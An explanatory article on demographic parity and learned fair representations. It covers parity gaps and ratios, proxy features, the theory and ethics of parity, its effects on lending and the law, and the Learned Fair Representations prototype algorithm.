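# Demographic parity and learned fair representations

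## What demographic parity requires and what a fair representation is

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. A decision rule satisfies it if the rate of favourable outcomes is the same in every social group. For example, a bank that approves 40 per cent of men's applications must also approve 40 per cent of women's. The criterion is also called statistical parity or independence. A fair representation is a recoded version of people's data that doesn't let anyone work out which group a person belongs to. Since 2013, machine-learning researchers have built such representations in the hope that any decision rule trained on the recoded data will satisfy demographic parity, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose.

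Some notation helps. A is the sensitive attribute, the group membership on which decisions should not depend, such as sex or race; with two groups it takes the values 0 and 1. X is a person's data. Y is the label, the outcome to predict, which is 1 if favourable (the borrower repays) and 0 if not. A classifier is a rule, usually one that a computer has fitted to past cases, for turning a person's data into a prediction Ŷ, which is a guess at Y or the decision that follows from the guess. Demographic parity is then the equation

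P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

or, for any number of groups, the requirement that Ŷ be statistically independent of A. The label Y does not appear in it.

### The gap, the ratio and the threshold

Real decision rules rarely satisfy the equation exactly. The parity gap measures how far they deviate from it, as the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give an example with ten job applicants in which four of the five men and two of the five women succeed, so the gap is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. They prefer the difference because it is the numerator of the usual test for whether two proportions differ, but they concede that there is an equally good case for using a ratio.

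The ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. Under the four-fifths or 80 per cent rule, which McNamara, Ong and Williamson note in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated, this ratio should be at least 0.8. The gap and the ratio can disagree. An employer who hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of the other has a gap of only 0.01 but fails the rule with a ratio of 0.5, while one who hires 90 and 75 per cent has a gap of 0.15 but passes with a ratio of 0.83. Anyone who writes parity into a contract or a regulation therefore has to specify which measure applies.

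When a classifier outputs a score and the decision-maker accepts everyone above a threshold, parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another. Suppose a bank scores applicants by their estimated probability of repayment. Half of group 0 score 0.6 and the other half 0.4, while half of group 1 score 0.9 and the other half 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the bank accepts 50 per cent of each group, so the parity gap is zero. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.7, it accepts half of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

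The stronger condition is that the whole distribution of scores be the same in each group, which gives equal rates at every threshold. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define parity this way in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They measure the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of outcomes, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the parity gap. For the scores above, it is 1, the worst possible value, because the score always reveals the group.

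### Three related terms and a running example

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label Y is 1. Two other well-known criteria use this label. Equalised odds requires the true-positive rate (the share of people with Y = 1 whom the rule accepts) and the false-positive rate (the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts) each to be the same in every group. Calibration by group requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of Y = 1 in every group. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) states these two criteria and demographic parity as independence conditions. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A, equalised odds requires Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same label, and calibration requires Y to be independent of A among people with the same prediction.

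Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Group 0 has 600 applicants and a base rate of 50 per cent, so 300 would repay. Group 1 has 400 applicants and a base rate of 30 per cent, so 120 would repay. A perfect predictor accepts exactly the 420 who would repay. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds and calibration. But its acceptance rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the parity gap is 0.20 and the ratio is 0.60, well below four-fifths. A perfect predictor's parity gap always equals the difference in base rates.

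A parity gap of zero is no evidence that a classifier has picked the right people. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage lender whose applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 do. Its classifier accepts 1,800 of the first group and 600 of the second, 30 per cent each, so the parity gap is zero. But within each group it accepts 30 per cent of those who repay on time and 30 per cent of those who don't, as a lottery would on average. A third of the experienced workers it accepts repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers.

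An advantage of demographic parity is that an auditor can compute it without knowing who would have repaid their loans. Bargh and colleagues, at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Equalised odds can't be checked without reliable labels, which are often missing.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not work

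Deleting A from the data, an approach called fairness through unawareness, does not stop a classifier from using A indirectly, because other features stand in for it. Suppose that in the running example 480 of the 600 people in group 0 live in the north of the city, and only 80 of the 400 in group 1. A bank that lends to everyone in the north and to nobody else does not use A, but its parity gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, three times that of the perfect predictor. Lending by neighbourhood, known as redlining, has a long history.

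Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, reduce the problem to two equations. Let Y = X + noise and A = X + other noise, with the two noises independent. Among people with the same X, knowing A doesn't help predict Y. But across the whole population, Y and A are correlated because both depend on X. Deleting A secures independence only among people with the same X, while parity requires it across the whole population.

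The effect of deleting A on the parity gap varies a lot in practice. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the sensitive attribute on several datasets. On US census records, where the task was to predict an income above $50,000 and A was sex, the gap was 16.48 percentage points with A and 16.65 without it. On data about American communities, where the task was to predict violent crime and A was whether the black share of the population exceeded a cut-off, the gap fell from 40.14 to 38.07. Deletion made a large difference only on the Dutch census of 2001, where the task was to predict a prestigious occupation and A was sex. There the gap fell by about half, from 34.91 to 17.92, which is still large. Measuring the gap requires A, so anyone who discards A permanently can't check how much deletion helped.

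One can also delete the features that stand in for A. Kamiran and Calders removed the features most correlated with A one after another, and accuracy usually fell along with the gap. Nearly all the alternatives they tested, which relabelled, reweighted or resampled the training data, achieved a better combination of accuracy and gap. With rich data, it is also unclear what to delete. Dwork and colleagues suggest that in years of online activity, group membership may be "embedded holographically in the history", so that no single field carries it. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends on Facebook.

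### Regulator, data producer and data consumer

If no column is safe to keep and none is clearly the source of the problem, the alternative is to transform all of the data at once. An encoder is a function that takes a person's data X, and in some designs also A, and outputs a representation Z. Z may be a list of numbers, a cleaned copy of the original record, or a category, and the encoder may add random noise.

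The point of doing this as a separate step is that a separate party can do it. McNamara and colleagues describe three roles, with lending as the example:

- The data producer, perhaps a credit bureau, holds X and A. It builds the encoder and releases Z.
- The data consumer, perhaps a bank, receives Z and never X or A. It trains a classifier on Z and its own labels, such as its records of past loans. When a new customer applies, the producer encodes the application and the bank decides on the result.
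- The regulator, a government authority, oversees the arrangement and receives the producer's guarantees about fairness.

The scheme suits cases where the regulator does not trust the consumer, whose income depends on accurate predictions rather than parity. The producer does not need to see the bank's labels, which may be commercial secrets. It leaves the labels unaltered, so the bank still has a reason to predict them well. McNamara and colleagues think that dividing the roles increases transparency even when one organisation fills all three. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) had already proposed a two-party version, in which an impartial party builds the representation and a vendor may use only that representation.

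Everything rests on one short theorem. Suppose that Z is independent of A, meaning that the distribution of Z is the same in each group (making it so is called marginal alignment). Suppose also that the classifier takes only Z as input, plus perhaps some coin-flips of its own. Then for either group a,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z | A = a)

= Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where the sums run over all values z. The first line holds because, once z is fixed, the classifier has no other route to A. The second holds because Z is independent of A. The group a has dropped out of the last expression, so the acceptance rate is the same in both groups. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, reach the same result through the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no computation on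 Z can yield more information about A than Z already holds.

The proof does not use Y, so the same representation can be used for loans this year and insurance next year, with parity in both. It also covers scores, since replacing "Ŷ = 1" with "the score exceeds t" shows that the rates agree at every threshold t. But the second assumption can fail in practice without anybody noticing. If the bank gives the classifier a field from the original application form along with Z, the theorem no longer applies.

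A similar result holds for equalised odds. If the distribution of Z is the same in each group among people with the same label (class-conditional alignment), the same two-line argument, applied separately to Y = 0 and Y = 1, shows that error rates are equal across groups. The producer must then choose the label in advance, as Kairouz and colleagues point out, and the guarantee covers only that label.

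Independence of Z from A is sufficient but not necessary for parity. A bank that can see A and accepts 180 of the 600 applicants in group 0 and 120 of the 400 in group 1 satisfies parity exactly, at 30 per cent each, without recoding the data. Independence is necessary only if every classifier that could be trained on Z must satisfy parity. If Z is not independent of A, then some set of values of Z is more common in one group than in the other, and a classifier that accepts exactly the people with those values has a parity gap. A fair representation is therefore useful mainly when its producer cannot know or control what the consumer will do with it.

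An encoder that gives everyone the same Z, or pure noise, makes Z independent of A but useless to the bank. Keeping enough of X in Z for good predictions is harder, and encoders that manage this usually reach independence only approximately. The parity gap of any classifier that uses Z is then at most the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. McNamara and colleagues show that this distance does not limit the ratio in the same way. Suppose six of the 600 people in group 0 receive a value of Z that nobody in group 1 receives, and the two distributions otherwise nearly coincide. No classifier can have a gap much above 0.01, but one that accepts only those six people has a ratio of zero. A regulator who applies the four-fifths rule therefore needs a stricter guarantee than one who limits the gap.

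### Origins before 2013

Research on parity in classifiers is a few years older than research on fair representations. In 2010 Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. Their goal, according to the abstract reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), was a classifier whose output is independent of a given sensitive attribute, for cases where the labels come from a biased decision process.

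Their best-known method starts from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats a person's features as independent of one another once the label is known. Kamishima and colleagues explain that the method in effect fits one such classifier for each group. It then shifts the counts of favourable and unfavourable labels in the two groups a little at a time, measuring the gap after each shift, until the gap is close to zero. The direction of each shift depends on whether the classifier accepts fewer people than the training data would warrant, which keeps the total number of acceptances roughly stable. When Kamishima and colleagues tested the method again, it still achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than methods with a fairness constraint built into their training. But it repairs one classifier for one label, so a bank that wants to predict a second label has to repeat the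 process.

The intermediate recoding that several vendors could share comes from the framework of Dwork and colleagues. Their main concern was individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, and they held that parity alone was not enough. They assume a measure d(x, y) of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, and require that the chances of each outcome for x and y differ by no more than d(x, y). Within that limit, the vendor uses the rule that serves it best, which can be found by linear programming. This requirement leads to parity if the two groups as a whole are close together under d, but may not if they are far apart. In that case, Dwork and colleagues enforce parity by mapping each member of the protected group to a random member of the other group, keeping the distances as small as possible while spreading the protected group evenly over the other.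 Members of the protected group then receive the decisions of the people they are mapped to.

There were two obstacles to using this method. First, somebody had to supply the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they called its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their work. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* later eased this requirement with a learning algorithm that queries the measure a limited number of times instead of needing all of it. Second, the linear program assigns outcomes to a fixed list of people and has no rule for new applicants. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues addressed both problems by learning the recoding and a restricted form of the distance measure from data. Their encoder describes each person as a mixture of a few prototypes, and it can be applied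 to people who were not in the training data.

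## Deciding whether demographic parity is the right requirement

A fair representation imposes demographic parity on every decision made with it, so whoever commissions one must first decide whether parity suits those decisions. People defend parity for different reasons. Some believe the groups differ only in how well the data describe them. Others accept that the groups really differ but attribute the difference to injustice. Still others see the favourable outcome as a good to be shared out, regardless of any predictions about the recipients. Each reason supports parity in different cases and faces different objections.

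### Groups that differ only in the measurements

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to use from the data it has. A university may care about grit, for example, but have only applicants' scores on a self-report questionnaire. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect the qualities accurately. Another, "we're all equal", is that the qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large difference between groups in the data comes from the measurement.

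Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African American candidates. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. If the police arrest one group more often for the same offences, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high, and a model trained on the records will reproduce the error.

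Parity does no harm if the groups are equal, and Friedler and colleagues prove a version of this. They measure discrimination by how much a decision process changes the distance between groups, relative to how much it changes distances within them. If the groups lie within ε of each other in the qualities that matter, and the decision rule places them within ε′ of each other in outcomes, the distance between them changes by at most the larger of ε and ε′. The discrimination measure is then at most that number divided by δ, the size of a small random shift that Friedler and colleagues apply to the data to avoid dividing by zero.

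The same reasoning is an argument against parity when the groups really differ, because giving both groups the same outcomes removes a real difference between them. Friedler and colleagues call this discrimination against the better-performing group, whose members receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group. The theorem therefore supports parity only for someone who already accepts that "we're all equal", and nobody can check that assumption from the data because the data's accuracy is in dispute.

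They offer a second reading of the assumption, in which the decision-maker treats the groups as equal even if they are not, because any difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. A university that wants to admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate might reason this way. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the second is a moral claim, which no study of test questions could confirm or refute.

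### Groups that differ because of injustice

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes measurement bias, which distorts the record of people's abilities, from "life's bias", which makes people with the same potential at birth develop different abilities. It uses an example from Reuben Binns, in which credit records show women repaying less often than men. The records may be misleading because lenders are more lenient when men pay late. Or they may be accurate because women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder, but the difference may still be unjust.

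The argument for parity in the second case is based on responsibility. It seems unfair to disadvantage people for things they don't control, and a woman controls neither a lender's leniency towards men nor the social arrangements that leave her raising children alone. Anyone who wants to keep that leniency from affecting lending decisions has a similar reason to keep those social arrangements from affecting them. On this view, a decision-maker should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them look different.

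Applying the principle requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians consider an inequality unjust if the people affected are not responsible for it. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect native talent and motivation, as long as social class at birth doesn't influence them and the institutions producing them do the most for the worst off. On another view, parents do nobody an injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences between groups. Regulators who agree on all the facts about an applicant pool could therefore still disagree about whether to require parity.

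Hertweck and colleagues set out this principle to reject it as a general rule. They imagine a severe congenital disease that is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A prenatal therapy cures the disease but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect predictor identifies which fetuses need it. The predictor assigns the therapy more often to the group near the factories, so it violates parity, and the cause of the violation is plainly unjust. Yet everyone gets the treatment that is best for them, and enforcing parity would either leave some people ill or give others migraines with no benefit.

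One counterexample is enough to defeat a universal rule, but this one depends on nobody wanting a therapy they don't need. Many people would want a loan or a university place even if a perfect predictor predicted that they would fail. Hertweck and colleagues answer that these benefits are also mixed, since a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding. This is true of some applicants, but in lending and admissions someone will usually have a complaint whichever rule applies, so whether parity is the right requirement there remains an open question.

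### A good to share out

Hertweck and colleagues' other counterexample supports parity where no injustice has occurred. Drones are rescuing people after a flood. One group lives mostly in the city and the other in the suburbs, because people mildly prefer to live near members of their own group. A drone is more likely to save someone where people live close together, so a system that maximises lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city. Members of the urban group might then be ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think this is unfair because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody loses their claim to it by living in a suburb. They would still compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved, and they concede that this example is less secure than the first.

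Here parity is a claim about how to distribute something, and the accuracy of the predictions is irrelevant. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) formalize the difference in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Suppose a decision-maker wants decisions to cost each group the same on average. If every rejection costs the applicant the same amount, whether or not they would have repaid, then equal average costs mean equal rejection rates, which is demographic parity. If rejection costs only people who would have repaid, the result is a variant of equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates.

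A useful test is therefore to ask what a person with Y = 0 loses by being turned down. Someone left on a roof in a flood loses as much as anyone else, even if a rescue attempt was unlikely to succeed. A borrower who would have defaulted may lose nothing, or even avoid a debt.

### Objections from accuracy

Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who satisfies parity in bad faith. It interviews the same share of each group but deliberately picks unqualified people from one of them, then later cites their poor performance to justify discrimination. In another of their examples, which involves no malice, one group steers its most talented members into engineering and the other steers them into finance. A firm that knows only the second group's culture recruits people with a finance background from both groups at equal rates, and so misses the most talented members of the first.

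A defender can answer that parity was only ever meant as one requirement among several, and that a data consumer that loses money on every bad loan has no reason to choose badly on purpose. But the consumer could still choose badly out of ignorance, and the answer concedes that parity determines only how many members of a group succeed, not which ones. A representation that equalises the groups also has to keep the information that identifies the able members of each.

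Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the running example, a bank that knew exactly who would repay could make 300 loans in group 0 and 120 in group 1 without a single default. To make the same number of loans under parity, it has to accept 42 per cent of each group, or 252 and 168 people. It then refuses 48 people who would have repaid and lends to 48 who will default. (The general lower limit on such errors comes in "What parity costs when base rates differ".)

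The best reply is that the predictor is perfect only at predicting the recorded label. If lenders have recorded women's late payments as defaults and overlooked men's, a predictor that matches the records perfectly will repeat the leniency towards men. This reply works only for those who distrust the labels. Someone who trusts them can still argue that the base rates are unjust, but must then admit that they are accepting worse predictions to correct an injustice, and explain why the bank and the refused applicants should bear the burden of correcting it.

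The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to two rooms. A predictor reads each coin and forecasts heads if the chance is above one half. It is hard to see how anyone could predict more fairly, yet the predictor can violate nearly every statistical criterion of fairness. Suppose room A has 60 people with a chance of 0.7 and 40 with a chance of 0.2, while room B has 50 people at 0.6 and 50 at 0.4. The base rate is 50 per cent in both rooms, but the predictor forecasts heads for 60 per cent of room A and 50 per cent of room B. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he examines, only calibration within groups can be a condition of a fair predictor.

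The obvious response is that a forecast about a coin gives nobody anything, and that rooms filled at random have no history. Hedden allows for this, since his claim is about predictive algorithms, and a society can still be unjust in who gets which coin or in how it uses the forecasts. His argument succeeds, I think, against anyone who regards parity as part of predicting fairly, but it doesn't affect the argument about drones.

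A decision-maker also can't avoid the choice by requiring several criteria together. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Many criteria compare the two groups' averages of some function of people's data. For parity, the function is 1 for people whom the classifier accepts and 0 for everyone else. If the groups' data differ in distribution, then even when any finite set of these functions have equal averages, some other function has unequal ones. The theorem counts every difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody minds, so it does not show that parity is pointless. But it does mean that a regulator can't treat a parity gap of zero as proof of fairness. The paper also shows that no score can satisfy both parity and calibration by group when base rates differ, so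 anyone who accepts Hedden's conclusion has to give up parity of scores in those cases.

### Levelling down

A bank that lends to nobody satisfies demographic parity. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that methods for enforcing fairness often reach equality by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone else. They blame this on measuring fairness only as a gap between groups, and propose "levelling up" instead, by raising the groups that fall below an acceptable standard.

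In the running example, a bank that knows exactly who will repay can reach a parity gap of zero in several ways:

| Policy | Loans to group 0 | Loans to group 1 | Repayers refused | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 300 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity, same number of loans | 252 | 168 | 48 | 48 |
| Parity by cutting group 0 to 30 per cent | 180 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Parity by raising group 1 to 50 per cent | 300 | 200 | 0 | 80 |

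The third policy is pure levelling down, because 120 people in group 0 lose a loan and nobody in group 1 gains one. A regulator can prevent this by requiring parity and forbidding any fall in a group's acceptance rate. The bank then makes 80 bad loans, which hurt both it and the borrowers. This remedy is impossible when the number of places is fixed, as at a university, because one group's rate can rise only if another's falls. In that case, the places that one group loses at least go to people in another.

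Valdrighi and colleagues compare two aims that match this distinction. An egalitarian lender minimises the gap between the groups' rejection rates, while a Rawlsian lender minimises the rejection rate of whichever group has the higher one. They prove that putting more weight on the Rawlsian aim never lowers any group's acceptance rate. In their simulation with US credit scores, both lenders lowered the threshold for Black applicants. The Rawlsian lender left the threshold for white applicants near 600, while the egalitarian lender raised it to 700. However, someone who adopts the Rawlsian aim to avoid levelling down no longer requires parity, since a gap between the groups may remain.

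### Parity among people who are alike in a legitimate factor

A common compromise is conditional parity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among people who share some legitimate factor L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 1) for every value l.

Suppose 400 of the 600 applicants in group 0 have steady jobs, as do 160 of the 400 applicants in group 1. In each group, a bank accepts 60 per cent of the applicants with steady jobs and 15 per cent of the rest. The bank satisfies conditional parity exactly, but it accepts 45 per cent of group 0 and 33 per cent of group 1.

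Conditional parity addresses the complaint that plain parity ignores qualifications, but its defenders have to say which factors L are legitimate, and the same dispute recurs over that choice. If L is a constant, the criterion is plain demographic parity. If L is the label Y, it is equalised odds. If L is all of a person's data X, any rule that ignores A satisfies it, including one that lends by neighbourhood. Steady employment may look legitimate to a bank, but someone who blames the difference in employment on discrimination by employers will think that conditioning on it carries that injustice into lending.

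The compromise also makes a shared representation less useful because, as with equalised odds, the data producer has to choose L before building the encoder. A professional licence may be a legitimate factor in hiring but irrelevant to a loan, so a representation built for one may not suit the other.

### Whether parity helps the group it is meant for

So far, the arguments have taken it for granted that acceptance benefits the person accepted. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examine that assumption with a model of lending. Each applicant has a credit score x and repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. A repaid loan earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's score, while a default costs the bank money and lowers the score. The expected change in the score of a borrower who starts at x is

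Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. Rejection leaves the score as it was. The effect of a lending policy on a group is the sum of Δ(x) over the members who get loans, divided by the size of the group.

Liu and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeds 150/225, or two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80 per cent. People whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80 per cent would therefore benefit on average from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make. As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score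 rises at first, then falls, and with enough lending ends up lower than if the bank had made no loans.

Parity makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group than it would by choice. Whether this helps depends on how far along that curve it pushes the group. Liu and colleagues prove that, for some range of group sizes, parity improves the group's average score compared with profit maximisation, provided there was room for improvement. They also prove that parity lowers the group's average score if lending to the group at the rate the bank prefers for the advantaged group would lower it, and the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. The bank then sets the common rate mainly to suit the majority. Profit maximisation never lowers the disadvantaged group's average score in this model, as long as the bank risks more on a loan than the borrower does.

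"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests its lending model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18 per cent of the population and white borrowers as 82 per cent. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent more cautiously and parity did not lower the average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case, but the paper's theory shows that it can under other conditions. It can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a fairness requirement.

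If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group under every policy, and parity helps in a wider range of cases, which strengthens the argument from measurement bias. But the model covers only one round of lending, uses the average credit score as its measure of welfare, and assumes that a refusal does no damage. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who can predict the effects of loans this well should aim directly at improving the group's scores, within a limit on the bank's lost profit, instead of using parity as a substitute.

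Valdrighi and colleagues extended the model to test whether a fairer policy can eventually benefit the bank too. A bank that lends to people just below its break-even point loses a little now, but those who repay become better customers. In the simulations, applicants lost 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, while the gain for repayment varied from 37.5 to 150 points. If a Rawlsian bank gave fairness less than a minimum weight, there was always a higher weight that would have benefited the bank or its applicants and harmed neither. That minimum rose from 0.09 to 0.27 as the gain for repayment increased.

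The egalitarian aim, which corresponds to demographic parity, did not produce this benefit in a test with a gain of 75 points. The bank lost more by turning away white applicants, who made up 88 per cent of the data, than it gained from new Black customers. Its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

They also found that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge such policies. In a simulation where loans could only lower scores, more lending to Black applicants made the bank's later predictions more accurate, because borrowers who had defaulted became less likely to repay and so were easier to reject correctly.

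### Disparate-impact law

Disparate-impact law resembles demographic parity but doesn't require it. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a worker can challenge a hiring practice that selects one group at a much lower rate, and the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. A gap in selection rates can therefore support a claim but doesn't settle it, which makes the law closer to conditional parity. Hertweck and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for such claims, but cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard limit. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests, so some ways of enforcing parity are illegal. Federal enforcement has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December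 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. Neither step repeals Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It sets no general numerical threshold, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes duties to examine data for bias but no parity target.

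### Questions to answer before requiring parity

The first question is whether the outcome is a benefit that groups should share. Liu and colleagues mention computer advertisements in the 1980s, which targeted men and arguably contributed to the present gender gap in computing. Equal exposure to advertisements is easy to defend because seeing one does little harm and people's interest depends partly on what they have seen. Equal rates of a treatment with serious side effects are much harder to defend.

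A decision-maker also needs to know whether the base rates differ and, if so, why. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for a difference before relying on parity, since a large one brings parity into conflict with equalised odds. The difference may come from biased measurement, unjust circumstances or something that nobody considers unjust. The case for parity is strongest when the cause is biased measurement. It is weaker when the cause is unjust circumstances, because the decision-maker still has to show that this decision is a good place to compensate for them.

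The choice also depends on how far the labels can be trusted. If they are trustworthy, equalised odds is an alternative that allows perfect prediction. An auditor who can't rely on the labels can use only the parity gap.

Finally, the three parity policies in the table above all have a gap of zero, but one denies loans to 120 creditworthy people and another leaves 80 people with debts they can't repay. A regulator who specifies only the gap lets the bank choose who bears the errors.

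## The first method: recoding people as mixtures of prototypes

A data producer who has chosen demographic parity still needs an encoder. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues published the first algorithm for learning such an encoder, called Learned Fair Representations (LFR). Their paper received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2023, and the award committee credited it with introducing fairness to a broader machine-learning community.

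LFR describes each person by how closely they resemble each of a small number of prototypes, which are invented people whose data the algorithm chooses. The algorithm tries to choose them so that both groups resemble each prototype to the same degree on average.

### Assigning people to prototypes

There are K prototypes, and each prototype v_k is a list of numbers in the same format as a person's data x. In lending, it would have an income, a length of employment and so on. The encoder first measures how far the person is from each prototype:

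d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)²

Here x_i is the person's value for feature i, v_ki is the prototype's, and the weight α_i determines how much that feature counts. The encoder then turns the distances into assignments with a formula called the softmax:

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

An applicant's assignments lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and depend only on the differences between the applicant's distances to the prototypes. With two prototypes, an applicant at the same distance from both gets (0.5, 0.5), one who is 0.4 closer to the first gets (0.60, 0.40), and one who is 3 closer to the first gets (0.95, 0.05).

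The algorithm learns a separate set of weights α_i for each group. Zemel and colleagues wanted to allow for different qualities mattering in different groups, as in the earlier example of engineering and finance. On US census data with sex as A, the weights differed most for the feature "never married", which was weighted more heavily for women.

This flexibility means that two people with identical data can get different assignments. Suppose the data have one feature, the prototypes are at 0 and 3, and two applicants from different groups are both at 1. If the weight for the first applicant's group is 1, the distances are 1 and 4 and the assignments are (0.95, 0.05). If the weight for the second applicant's group is 0.1, the distances are 0.1 and 0.4 and the assignments are (0.57, 0.43). The producer also has to know A for every new applicant to use the right weights.

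### The three terms of the loss

The algorithm learns the prototypes, the feature weights and a score w_k for each prototype by minimising

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

where A_z, A_x and A_y are constants that the producer sets. (They have nothing to do with the sensitive attribute A.)

The first term measures the difference between the groups. Let m_k(a) be the average of M_k(x) over the members of group a in the training data. Then

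L_z = Σ_k |m_k(0) − m_k(1)|

This is 0 if both groups have the same average assignment to every prototype. It is 2, the maximum, if no prototype has members of both groups assigned to it.

The second term measures how much of the original data the assignments preserve. The algorithm tries to reconstruct each person n as a blend of the prototypes, in proportion to the assignments, and adds up the squared errors:

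x̂_n = Σ_k M_k(x_n) v_k and L_x = Σ_n ‖x_n − x̂_n‖²

Without L_x and L_y, the algorithm could bring L_z to zero by giving everyone the same assignments.

The third term measures how well the assignments predict the label. Each prototype has a score w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores weighted by their assignments:

ŷ_n = Σ_k M_k(x_n) w_k and L_y = −Σ_n [y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)]

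The logarithms penalise confident mistakes heavily. A borrower who repays adds 0.11 to L_y if the prediction was 0.9, but 2.30 if it was 0.1. To compute this term, the producer needs the labels for at least one task, whereas under the division of roles in lending described earlier, the bank could keep its labels to itself.

Zemel and colleagues write L_x and L_y as sums over everyone in the training data, while the parity term, L_z, never exceeds 2. With tens of thousands of people, those sums would far outweigh it. In their University of Toronto lecture *Algorithmic Fairness*, Ren and MacKay (2019) average over people instead. LFR implementations should do the same, so that the weights have roughly the same effect on small and large datasets.

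### Fitting and tuning

Zemel and colleagues minimised the loss with L-BFGS, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the loss. They fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for each of the other two constants, plus 0 for A_z. They chose the combination that did best on validation data held out from fitting. According to the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Learning Fair Representation*, they tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that more prototypes gave better accuracy and worse fairness.

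In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) found that LFR was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck during training. They got good results after running it with 100 different settings on each split of the data.

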